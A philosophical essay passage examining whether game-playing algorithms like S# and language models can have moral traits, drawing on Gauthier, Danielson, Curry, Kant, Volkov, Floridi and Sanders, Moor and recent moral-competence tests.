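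A defender of Gauthier can point out that the constrained maximiser who keeps her word finishes with 3 points, more than the 1 she would have had if nobody had trusted her. The shopkeeper, by contrast, ends up with a burnt shop and would have done better without his disposition. Perhaps, then, an act is rational when it belongs to a plan that still leaves the agent ahead, which would make it rational to keep agreements but not to carry out failed threats. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (online 2009) connects Gauthier's theory with resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan one had good reason to adopt even when another act would now leave one better off.

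Gauthier later moved in a similar direction. In the essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, he rejects the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". He holds that rational people follow strategies which together give everyone more than they would get if each made the best reply to the others. On this theory, two people who leave each other with 1 point when both could have had 3 are not fully rational. But the person Gauthier set out to persuade cares only about her own total, and 5 points is still more than 3 when she chooses, so she can fairly ask why she should accept the new definition of rationality. Still, anyone who finds it plausible that rational people could trust each other in a single Prisoner's Dilemma has some reason to prefer the later theory.

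### People with nothing to offer

A constrained maximiser restrains herself only towards people whose cooperation is worth having. A patient with advanced dementia cannot keep an agreement, notice that someone has broken one, or offer anything in return, so there is no bargain for anyone to honour. Gauthier accepted this consequence and placed animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities outside a morality that rests on mutual benefit.

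Gauthier's theory contains one other protection, a proviso that he adapted from John Locke. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains that the proviso forbids people to worsen others' situation unless they must do so to avoid worsening their own, but does not require them to help others. It would therefore forbid a carer to steal the patient's savings, but would not oblige anyone to feed the patient. Even the protection against theft is doubtful in her case. Gauthier defends the proviso by arguing that people will not willingly keep a bargain that begins from coercion or theft, and that reason does not apply if no one expects to bargain with her.

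Constrained maximisers need not be callous. Sobel (1996), in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, notes that Gauthier's definition does not require them to exclude straightforward maximisers from the benefits of their cooperation, and presumably they may be generous to the patient as well. But the theory only permits such generosity, while most people think somebody owes her care. Her relatives might insist on her care as part of their own bargains with others, though this would protect only patients whose relatives are willing and able to bargain for them.

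Perhaps the best reply is the weaker claim that fair dealing among people who need each other may be one part of morality, with compassion or respect as another. Gauthier could not give this reply, because he wanted to build morality from self-interest alone, but others can. If the weaker claim is right, an agent that cooperates reliably with useful partners has one part of morality and may lack the rest.

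### Danielson's artificial agents

Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, tested Gauthier's argument with computer programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He entered these agents in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, where the moral agents outscored their amoral competitors. The agents can test one another's principles before they move, and can copy principles that do well. This makes Gauthier's vague idea of translucency precise enough to program.

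Danielson's conditional cooperator checks whether its partner would return cooperation, and cooperates if so. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when its own cooperation is both sufficient and necessary to secure the partner's, so it defects against a partner that would cooperate even in return for defection. If two conditional cooperators each decide by running the other's program, neither ever finishes, so a designer must add a rule that stops the loop, for example by letting a program cooperate at once with an exact copy of itself.

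With the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, the rules lead to these scores for the agent in each row:

| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
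| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both of Danielson's cooperators beat the defector in a game that each pair plays only once. This is an important result for the view that morality is rational, since standard game theory implies that rational players must defect in such a game. But the reciprocal cooperator comes first only because it exploits the one agent that would never harm anybody, as the first column shows. It treats every other agent exactly as the conditional cooperator does.

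Danielson discussed this problem in a chapter titled "A Moral Monster?". The best defence available to him is that the apparent monster, the reciprocal cooperator, protects cooperation by stopping unconditional cooperators from becoming common. In a population of only conditional and unconditional cooperators, both kinds always score 3, so nothing keeps the number of unconditional ones down. Once they are more than half the population, a new defector averages over 3 points and does better than the residents. If players copy whatever scores well, defection then spreads. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this because an unconditional cooperator gets nothing from them, so its strategy dies out.

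The argument about populations is sound, but it does not justify the reciprocal cooperator's behavior. That agent would exploit a generous partner just as readily in a world without defectors, because its second check is only whether it can get away with defecting. A person who worried that generosity encourages cheats could warn generous people or decline to deal with them, rather than exploit them. Still, nobody suffers when one program takes points from another, so the charge against such an agent is strongest when it works with people.

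Danielson returned to the subject in *Competition among Cooperators* (2002), which simulated competition between different kinds of reciprocal agent. Reciprocity proved necessary but not sufficient for the best cooperation, and in some simulations a hierarchy formed in which some cooperators exploited others. In an encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, he describes how the field came to expect less of ethics. In his early work, he expected it to produce cooperation in a game played once. Later researchers turned to repeated games, where infinitely many strategies are stable once enough players adopt them, and the difficulty is choosing among them. An unfair bargain that one player enforces by punishment can be as stable as a fair one, so stability is no test of which strategies are moral. Danielson also warns that a program might behave well without helping to explain human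 ethics, just as the computer Deep Blue played chess well without helping to explain how people play.

### Curry's theory and the evidence from 60 societies

Gauthier and Danielson make arguments about what rational agents would do, whereas Oliver Scott Curry, a researcher at Oxford's Institute of Cognitive and Evolutionary Anthropology, holds that actual human morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in social life. This again defines morality by its function, with the advantage that Curry derives a list of specific moral values from game theory and can check whether people hold them.

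In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested whether seven cooperative behaviours are considered morally good across societies. They searched an archive of ethnographies, anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies, for passages on morality in 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions. They found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the three researchers coded every paragraph for whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and someone else who did not know the hypothesis coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. After the coders settled their disagreements, 761 paragraphs remained, containing 962 moral judgments.

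| Behaviour | Problem it helps to solve | Judgments that it is good | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helping kin** | Sharing resources with relatives | 214 | 47 |
| **Helping one's group** | Coordinating for mutual benefit | 127 | 44 |
| **Reciprocating** | Dilemmas open to free riders | 151 | 43 |
| **Being brave** | Settling conflicts by displays of strength | 101 | 32 |
| **Respecting superiors** | Settling conflicts by deference | 133 | 35 |
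| **Dividing disputed resources** | Bargaining | 17 | 9 |
| **Respecting property** | Conflicts over possession | 218 | 54 |

All but one of the 962 judgments were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other passages recorded respect for property among them.

The result of 961 to 1 is so lopsided partly because of the method. The coders could count the phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" alone as evidence of approval, even though the approval in such phrases often comes from the ethnographer who chose them. The coders' initial agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources. But they disagreed only about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgment, never about whether the judgment was favourable, so better coding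 would probably not have found many societies that condemn cooperation. It is less certain that every society holds all seven values. The median society had evidence for five, and the evidence for fairness came from only nine societies. Curry and colleagues attribute some of the gaps to thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the values.

The study therefore gives good support to a claim about what people consider good. It doesn't show that everything on the list really is good, and deference to superiors is an obvious item to doubt. Morality may also contain more than cooperation. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people everywhere condemn hitting a stranger in the face, and that outrage at sexual acts with animals has nothing to do with anyone being a bad cooperator. In another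 comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to bans on selling kidneys, which block trades that both sides want. Curry and colleagues answered that people condemn harm when it is uncooperative and accept it as punishment or self-defence, and they hope to explain much of sexual morality in a similar way. Their reply about harm is good, but the rest is a plan for research, as they largely admit.

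Bloom's other objection, which matters more for machines, is that the need to cooperate cannot alone account for morality, because rats and dogs cooperate and treat cooperative partners differently from uncooperative ones, yet presumably have no idea of right or duty. Curry and colleagues describe their theory as an account of what morality is for, from which researchers can derive predictions about psychology. They report support for several of these predictions, including that people's moral values vary along seven separate dimensions. But the supported predictions concern which behaviours people treat as moral, not what it takes to have an idea of duty. Researchers could therefore use the theory to show that an algorithm does a job that morality does in human societies, but not that it does the job in the way that makes people moral. D'Arms and Kitcher's complaint that game models omit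 moral motives is still unanswered.

Curry's version accounts for people who cannot reciprocate somewhat better than Gauthier's does. The coders looked for care of a frail relative as an example of helping kin, and for taking risks to help others as an example of bravery. But years of unheroic care for a frail stranger still have no obvious place on the list. On loyalty to a bad cause, Curry and colleagues hold that people condemn cooperation only when it interferes with some larger cooperation, as when thieves stand by each other in a bank robbery.

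### How S# fares

On Gauthier's account, S#'s loyalty in the published experiments does not yet count as moral. The games had no known last round, so keeping a fair bargain with a partner who would retaliate was already the profitable choice. A straightforward maximiser with some foresight would have done the same. To find out whether S# has anything like Gauthier's constraint, researchers would have to give it a chance to defect without retaliation, for instance in a round that both players know is the last.

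S# might well pass, because its satisficing rule takes no account of how many rounds remain. It would then forgo 2 points, as Gauthier's constrained maximiser does. But a constrained maximiser restrains herself because the terms are fair and her partner is doing his part. S# would show the same restraint while collecting 4 points to its partner's 1.5, a bargain that a constrained maximiser would neither propose nor accept from the losing side. S# also exploits weak partners, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

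Curry's theory is more favourable to S#. His category of reciprocity includes returning favours, punishing injuries and forgiving those who make amends, which fairly describes how S# behaves with a cooperative partner. People in most of the societies he studied would approve of a person who behaved this way, so Crandall could defend the modest version of his claim, that S# acts in ways people commonly count as moral. The theory might also count some of S#'s less attractive behaviour as moral, since it treats displays of dominance and submission as ways to settle a conflict with less harm. When S++ plays Chicken, it tries to bully its partner and gives in if the partner bullies harder. If that is moral too, calling S# moral is weaker praise than Crandall intended.

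The program's honesty fits Gauthier's picture more closely than its loyalty does. S# never considers breaking its word for gain, so its designers have in effect given it a standing disposition to keep agreements, and a partner who could read the code would see this. Gauthier thinks others have reason to trust that kind of agent, although S# falls short of it when it changes strategy and leaves an announced plan unfinished. However, Gauthier recommends keeping fair agreements with people who will keep theirs, whereas S# is equally faithful to a threat that enforces an unfair bargain. A constrained maximiser also has no general duty to tell the truth, and may mislead a stranger with whom she has no agreement and from whom she expects nothing.

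Honesty is also a weak spot in Curry's theory. Curry and colleagues place truth-telling among the moral phenomena that their theory may or may not explain. They count fulfilling a contract as reciprocity, which covers honesty in the S# sense. For everything else, their underlying test is whether a behaviour promotes cooperation. A lie that kept two partners working together would pass, unless it damaged some larger cooperation.

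## The view that morality requires acting for the right reasons

According to theories that tie morality to cooperation, an agent should be judged mainly by how reliably it does its part, but a rival view holds that moral credit depends on the agent's reasons. If two people keep the same promise, one out of regard for the person she made it to and the other because breaking it would be bad for him, only the first earns moral credit. If this is right, no record of play, however good, could show that S# has moral traits.

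### Kant's shopkeeper and moral worth

The best-known example of this view comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because a reputation for fair dealing brings customers back. Kant holds that the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty therefore has no moral worth. Moral worth is the credit an act earns for the person who does it, and on Kant's view the shopkeeper earns none, even though he does nothing wrong.

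One argument for caring about motives is that the shopkeeper's motive produces fair prices only because honesty happens to be profitable on his street. If he moved to a railway station where customers never came back, the same motive would lead him to overcharge. Someone who charges fairly because customers are entitled to a fair price would still do so at the station. This argument is incomplete, since it gives no grounds for criticizing a self-interested shopkeeper whose circumstances never change. Kant's followers would add that even this man treats his customers only as a source of income.

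Kant denied moral worth to a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy, which many readers find too harsh. More recent philosophers, among them Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits, hold that an act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, even if the agent doesn't think of it as a duty. Arpaly's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. She gives Huck credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping Jim right.

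Kant requires a moral agent to grasp a moral law. On the revised view, Huck deserves credit despite his bad moral theory, so perhaps a program could deserve some credit with no theory at all. It would still have to be moved by the right reasons.

### The test applied to S#

Once S# and its partner have settled into cooperation, S# keeps cooperating because its payoffs meet its aspiration level. If continuing to cooperate is the right thing to do, that is presumably because the partner has done her part, expects S# to do the same and would lose if S# betrayed her. S# does not take these reasons into account when it compares its payoffs with its aspiration level.

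One way to test whether S# cooperates for its partner's sake is to change only the partner's payoff. Suppose that halfway through a game, the partner's payoff for mutual cooperation falls from 3 to 0.5 while S#'s stays at 3. The partner says nothing and goes on cooperating. Someone who had been cooperating partly for the partner's sake would have a reason to look for a better arrangement. S# carries on as before because it still earns 3, so by the shopkeeper test its loyalty has no moral worth.

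S# differs slightly from Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because he has worked out that honesty is profitable, and who would cheat at the station because honesty isn't profitable there. While its payoffs are good enough, S# doesn't compare cooperating with cheating. It is more like a shopkeeper who charges the marked price because the shop earns him a living and it has never occurred to him to charge more. Most people would rather buy from him than from the calculating shopkeeper, and they might like him better too. But his reason for charging fairly isn't that his customers deserve it, so Markovits and Arpaly would give him no more credit than Kant would.

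On this view, the program's honesty is not a moral trait either. S# never weighs a true announcement against a false one, so it has no reason, selfish or otherwise, for telling the truth, just as a cash till has none for printing the correct total.

### Whether a machine could act for reasons at all

S# fails the test because of a design that a programmer could change. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, argued that no such change would be enough, because machines cannot act for reasons in the sense that matters. They grant that a future weapon might make moral decisions as well as a human soldier does, but hold that deploying it would still be wrong because it could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) sets out their argument in order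 to reject it.

Purves and his co-authors argue first that it matters why a soldier kills. They imagine a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but feels nothing about the people he shoots, and a racist who enlists in a just war for the chance to kill people he hates but fires only at legitimate targets. Many people would object to sending either man, even if neither killed anyone whom a decent soldier would have spared. Purves and his co-authors also argue that acting for a reason requires a certain attitude. On one account, the agent must have something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of the act. On another, the consideration must strike the agent as important when the agent thinks about the act. They say that artificial intelligence can have neither attitude, so an autonomous weapon is at best like the sociopath. They do not call for an absolute ban, because they accept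 that such a weapon might be worth using if it made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) answers the first part by pointing out that real soldiers do not always act well. A machine that cannot act for a wrong reason may be preferable to troops who will probably act for right ones but might not, and only idealised troops would clearly be better. This is a reasonable point about which to deploy, but it does little to show that a machine deserves moral credit, because lacking bad motives, as a cash till does, is not the same as having good ones.

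A broader version of the reply is that human motives are mixed and partly hidden. People volunteer at a food bank because others are hungry and also because they like being thanked. Kant conceded that nobody can be sure, even in their own case, that self-love played no part in a dutiful act. So if moral worth required pure and proven motives, we could never confidently credit anyone with it. But we usually respond to mixed motives by giving partial credit for the good ones, and anyone can read S#'s procedure and see that it contains no good motive. The reply applies better to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can yet determine what drives their answers.

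The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the second part of the argument. It holds that viewing machines as rule-followers that cannot appreciate reasons ignores how machine learning works. A program that learns to play chess well becomes sensitive to material advantage and king safety. Its representations of these guide its moves, and it revises them when they lead to losses. A robot could learn in the same way to respond to the morally relevant facts in its area of work. It could also have what the essay calls "machine guilt", a painless internal state that represents having done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that causes the robot to revise how it rates its possible actions. The essay admits that such robots are a long way off but regards building them as an engineering problem.

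A small change to S++ shows what sensitivity to a moral reason might consist of. Suppose a designer made it measure success by the smaller of the two players' payoffs. Mutual cooperation would still count as 3, but the lopsided 4-and-1.5 bargain would count as only 1.5, the partner's share. With an aspiration of 2, the altered program would reject that bargain and accept the fair one. If the partner's payoff fell to 0.5 in the middle of a game, the program would start looking for an alternative, and so would pass the test that S# fails.

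Keeping track of someone's interests is not enough by itself. A confidence trickster follows his victim's interests closely, and even the unaltered S++ uses its partner's payoffs to work out how to punish. It also matters how the information is used, and the altered program uses it in the partner's favour. Purves and his co-authors would presumably answer that the program only handles a number and does not treat the partner's loss as a reason for anything. They would then need to explain what treating it as a reason adds. If it means having a belief-like state that guides conduct, the altered program has a crude one. If it means being conscious of the loss, the disagreement is about whether moral agency requires consciousness, which the argument about reasons has not settled.

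### The same dispute about evolutionary models

Philosophers who model the evolution of morality have argued about this gap between conduct and motive for more than 25 years. Brian Skyrms's model of the game Divide-the-Cake helped start the argument. In the game, two players each claim part of a prize worth 10, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than 10.

| | Partner claims 3 | Partner claims 5 | Partner claims 7 |
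|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Claim 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Claim 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In Skyrms's model, strategies that score above the population average spread, and those that score below it become rarer. From most starting mixtures, everyone ends up claiming 5. Skyrms took this as progress towards explaining where justice comes from.

This is the kind of model that D'Arms and Kitcher criticised for leaving out guilt and resentment. As Volkov reports, D'Arms added that such models make these feelings look pointless. In a population that claims 5, anyone who claims 7 gets nothing, so noticing the loss is enough to make him claim 5 again, and guilt isn't needed. Since real norms do rest on guilt and much else, D'Arms thought this counted against the models as explanations. A modeller could fairly reply that the model covers only the behaviour and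 that the feelings are a matter for psychology, but this gives up the claim to have explained justice.

J. McKenzie Alexander, who had built models of this kind himself, was more pessimistic. He concluded in 2007 that adding psychology to the agents would not help. A modeller can label a strategy "punish", but the model works the same way if the agents only act as if they are punishing. Alexander wanted to know why people really punish.

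Volkov illustrates the point with an imaginary population whose members recite their rules each morning. They are to punish anyone who shares unequally, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and to stop sharing if the people nearby have stopped and are doing better. They remind themselves that these rules bring them the most success they can expect, then behave exactly as moral people do. Volkov agrees that this world contains only expedience and no morality, yet an evolutionary model fits it as well as it fits ours.

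The example is harder to imagine in detail than it first seems. Volkov begins his paper by observing that people pay in cafés even when they could easily run off without paying. If the rule-followers calculate case by case, they will sometimes run, unlike moral people. If they always pay, they follow their rules even when doing so costs them money, so it is less obvious that they are merely expedient. They could be paying out of unexamined habit, like the contented shopkeeper. People can therefore behave morally without moral motives, but they would probably be acting out of habit rather than the shrewd calculation that the recitation suggests.

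### Volkov's emotional agents

Volkov answers the critics by choosing a definition of morality and building it into a model. He adopts what the philosopher Jesse Prinz calls epistemic emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. He admits that simple versions of this view fail in some cases. Someone may feel nothing when remembering a wrong they did 20 years ago, yet feel intense shame after tripping in front of a crush, which has nothing to do with morality. But Alexander claimed that models cannot capture any serious conception of morality, and a model that captures one plausible conception is enough to refute that.

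The second step is to understand emotions, as psychologists often do, by what sets them off and what they incline people to do. Unfair treatment or a blocked goal sets off anger, which inclines people to correct the offender even if this hurts both sides. Doing wrong sets off guilt, which inclines people to make amends. People don't always act on these inclinations. In Volkov's example, a dictatorship forces citizens to inform on their neighbours. They feel terrible guilt but do it anyway, so morality is present in them although their behaviour doesn't show it.

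His model places 200 agents in a network. Each starts with six neighbours, and the model then rewires about a tenth of the links at random. Neighbours play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The unemotional agents receive these payoffs and tend to copy whichever strategy is doing better around them. The emotional agents differ in three ways:

- They lose an amount *dₐ* whenever a partner defects.
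- When they cooperate and the partner defects, they may punish. This becomes more likely as their vengefulness *v* rises. Punishing gives them *v*, costs them *γ* and takes *δ* from the partner.
- They switch to defection only if the gain exceeds *dₐ*.

An emotional cooperator who punishes a defector therefore gets a payoff of 1 − *dₐ* + *v* − *γ*. In one set of simulations, Volkov used *dₐ* = 1, *v* = 2, *γ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 2. These values give the following payoffs against an unemotional partner.

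| | Emotional agent | Unemotional agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only the partner defects, no punishment** | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Only the partner defects, punishment follows** | 1.5 | – | 2 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In each round, a small share of agents also compare how their emotional and unemotional neighbours are doing, and may switch to the more successful type. Volkov intends this switching to represent natural selection, and the copying of strategies to represent learning.

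He ran each version 100 times for 10,000 rounds. With the values above, emotional and unemotional cooperators could coexist stably. When he lowered *dₐ* to 0.1 and *v* to 1.5, he found stable populations of emotional agents in which some cooperated and others defected. By his definition, these populations are completely moral, including the defectors, but the earlier ones are not, because some of their cooperators have no emotions.

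Volkov gives that odd-sounding verdict in reply to Alexander. Morality in this model lies in what influences an agent's choices, so an emotional defector differs from an unemotional one even when they make the same move. If we read the model as describing only behaviour, its anger mechanism corresponds to nothing. He also doubts that the rule-followers' world has any counterpart to an angry agent who lets a defector go because punishing looks unwise.

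### Whether a functional emotion answers the objection

Volkov calls his sketch "woefully bad" as a model of anger, and the payoffs support that judgment. An emotional cooperator who punishes a defector gets 1.5 points, while an unemotional victim gets 1. But the 1.5 includes the satisfaction *v*, which Volkov put into the model. If agents count that satisfaction when they compare the two types, as his description suggests, the model assumes some of the success of anger that it was meant to explain. Without *dₐ* and *v*, the punisher gets 0.5, less than someone who puts up with the betrayal. Punishment also cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2, below the 3 for cooperating, so anger might still be worthwhile if it keeps neighbours cooperative, but the reported simulations don't settle this.

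The trigger for the anger is a bigger problem. An emotional agent loses *dₐ* whenever its partner defects, even if it is defecting too. An agent that resents being cheated while it is cheating is upset about a loss, not a wrong. The agents also don't get angry on behalf of others or feel guilt, although guilt and the condemnation of wrongdoers were what D'Arms and Kitcher had originally found missing. Volkov proposes to add emotions one at a time, so these are gaps in a first sketch, not flaws in the approach.

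A sceptic can object to the approach itself by imagining that the rule-followers recite one more rule each morning, which tells them to subtract 1 from their tally when someone defects on them and add 2 if they retaliate. They would then have the model's anger but would seem no more moral than before. On this objection, a functional emotion is just a rule about how to behave under various conditions. Volkov replies that this cynical reading becomes less plausible as the mechanism becomes more complicated, until a description of its parameters begins to look like a description of a state of mind.

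Complexity seems the wrong thing to rely on, since tax software is complex too. Volkov would do better to focus on what the mechanism responds to. If it responded to unfairness as such, in unfamiliar cases and when other people were the victims, and if it moved the agent to act against its own interest, it would explain the agent's conduct rather than just restate it. But the account of emotions would then become an account of acting for reasons, in which whatever triggers the emotion serves as the reason. Kant's question would apply again, because the trigger would have to be what makes the response right.

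S# fails on this point. Its trigger strategies have both parts of functional anger, something that sets them off and a tendency to retaliate. But under the 4-and-1.5 bargain, a partner's refusal to be exploited sets them off. Anger at a victim for resisting is not moral indignation, even in a person who really feels it.

Volkov concedes that his models are of little help to anyone who thinks the most important part of morality is how emotions feel.

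### Tests of moral competence

Language models raise the problem in another form. They can state moral reasons fluently, but they learned to do so by predicting human text, so the reasons they state may have little to do with what produced their answers. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a proposal in *Nature* for distinguishing moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the proposal and includes comments from the philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote it.

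*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. It also lists the three obstacles identified in the proposal. The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. Moral multidimensionality means that a competent judge has to separate the many considerations that bear on a case from those that don't. The third obstacle is pluralism. A model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding any of them, and people in different cultures and professions have different standards for a good answer.

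The researchers want questions that no model could have seen in training, and questions designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what people want to hear. They also want testers to vary each question systematically. This turns the shopkeeper test into an experiment, in which the tester changes the moral reason to see whether the answer changes, and changes something irrelevant to see whether it stays the same. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model's answer should change when the party is added, but not when the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday.

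Some models have done badly at ignoring morally irrelevant details. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to how the options were presented. Even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models could not be upheld. The DeepMind proposal cites a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. The models in use in late 2026 are newer than those Oh and Demberg tested and may be more consistent. People's moral judgments also shift with wording, so some inconsistency is compatible with competence, though few people would change their minds about right and wrong because of a label.

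Others have tried to test the reasoning as well as the verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that the usual test cases come with their moral features already highlighted. They assess whether a model can find the relevant features, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgment and recognise when it needs more information. Someone then has to mark the answers, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) likens using one model to mark another to letting students mark each other's homework. It instead checks whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that should make no moral difference. This method needs no answer key, but a model that was consistently wrong would pass.

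*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses cross-examination instead. It classifies a model's argument by type and asks the standard critical questions for that type, on the theory that imitated reasoning should break down when someone challenges its individual steps. But a skilled advocate with no interest in the truth can also survive cross-examination. The paper also notes that research into models' internal workings cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations, so for now the evidence has to come from what models say and do.

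Experts disagree about how current systems would fare. May does not believe that they have moral competence, although he thinks future systems might. The Cosmos Institute essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* considers them probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because reasoning well about morality is different from being motivated by it. A shopkeeper can explain why honesty matters and still short-change customers. Most of the proposed tests ask models for judgments about cases, so a pass would show that a model recognises the right reasons. To show that it acts on them, a test would have to observe what it does when the right action is to its disadvantage.

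The two halves of the DeepMind test also separate language models from S#. If an experimenter renamed the moves in a game, S# would play exactly as before, a consistency that Oh and Demberg found missing in language models. S# would also play as before if the experimenter lowered its partner's payoff after cooperation had settled, and so it would fail that half of the test. A language model could at least mention that the deal had become unfair, and an experimenter could measure whether it would then give up any points to correct this.

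## Whether a moral agent needs a mind

The dispute about reasons left open whether a machine must be conscious to act for them. Some philosophers think we can call a machine a moral agent without settling this, because moral agents don't need minds. Others hold that a thing without a mind cannot do right or wrong, however well it behaves. On an intermediate view, a moral agent must grasp moral reasons but need not have inner experience.

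### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality". In their account, an agent is a system that is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules that govern those changes). Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, even if it has no feelings, free will or responsibility for what it does.

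Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer has chosen to describe. S# is interactive at any level that includes its play, since it reacts to its partner's moves and messages. It is also modestly autonomous. If a partner defects in two successive rounds, S# may reply differently the second time because in between it finished a stretch of *m* rounds, lowered its aspiration and switched to another expert. A strict reader could object that a stimulus still always comes first, since S# lowers its aspiration only after a round of play.

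Adaptability depends most on the level at which S# is described. If S# answers cooperation with defection early in a match and with cooperation 20 rounds later, someone who sees only the moves may conclude that its rules have changed, while someone who reads the code sees a single fixed procedure in which only the numbers vary.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* gives priority to the designer's level of description. It argues that a program that cannot modify the table of rules controlling it is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. S# seems to be such a program. But describing people in that much detail may disqualify them too. A neuroscientist might one day explain every change in a person's habits by fixed laws about how brain cells connect, and few of us would conclude that people had never been agents.

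S# also meets the moral condition. In the study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people played S++ for money, so its defections harmed them slightly by costing them some of their earnings.

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is good if all its actions respect a threshold on whatever the observer measures, and evil if any action violates that threshold. The observer could, for example, measure the average score of the agent's partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

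| What happens | Partner's average | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate throughout** | 3 | Respected | Respected | Respected |
| **Partner defects once, S# punishes for two rounds** | 2.33 | Respected | Respected | Violated |
| **S# holds its partner to the 4-and-1.5 bargain** | 1.5 | Respected | Violated | Violated |
| **S# always defects on a partner who always cooperates** | 0 | Violated | Violated | Violated |

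S# is capable of all four. Since one violation is enough, an S# that met enough different partners would count as evil at every threshold in the table. A standard this harsh would also condemn most people. Floridi and Sanders grant Crandall the point that sceptics usually deny, that S# falls within morality at all. But they give little support to the claim he cared about, that its traits are good, because that depends on a threshold someone else has to choose and defend.

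Their definition is also very broad. They accept that animals and organisations can be moral agents, so a dog that kills a person, the textbook case of nonmoral conduct, would presumably count as evil. Semler (2025), in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, objects with the example of a lion. Nobody expects a lion to comply with "killing is wrong", since the idea of wrongness means nothing to it, and nobody thinks it wrongs the gazelle. *Levels of abstraction and morality* makes the related objection that, on this account, a moral agent is essentially a system viewed at a particular level of abstraction.

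Brey (2014) offers another way to express Floridi and Sanders's point. He calls anything that contributes to morally important outcomes a "moral factor", and says an artefact can be one without being a moral agent. S# is clearly a moral factor. Calling it a moral agent as well seems to add only the suggestion that people could have expected it to do better, and mind-less morality gives no grounds for expecting that.

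The AI agents of 2026 pass the three tests more easily than S# does. They are language models that can run programs, search the web and send messages for a user. When a program fails, such an agent reads the error and tries something else, and it can take many steps after a single instruction. Its network usually stays fixed while it works, so whether it counts as adaptable depends, as with S#, on the level of description. But the tests are easy enough for a dog to pass, so it is not surprising that these agents pass them too.

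### Moor's four classes

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought "moral agent" covered too many different things. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes these classes:

| Class | What defines it | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethical impact agent** | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
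| **Implicit ethical agent** | Its designers have built ethical considerations into it | A cash machine that must give out the right amount |
| **Explicit ethical agent** | It identifies ethical information and works out what to do in varied situations | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
| **Full ethical agent** | It can also make ethical judgments as a conscious being with intentions and free will | A normal adult human |

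S# is an impact agent because it affects what people earn. It is also an implicit ethical agent because of its honesty, which its designers built in much as a bank makes sure that the printed receipt matches the cash. Moor says that implicit agents have "a kind of built-in virtue", which is close to how Crandall talks. But Moor says vice can be built in too. His example is a computer that a virus has configured to send spam, and S#'s opening aggression is arguably another.

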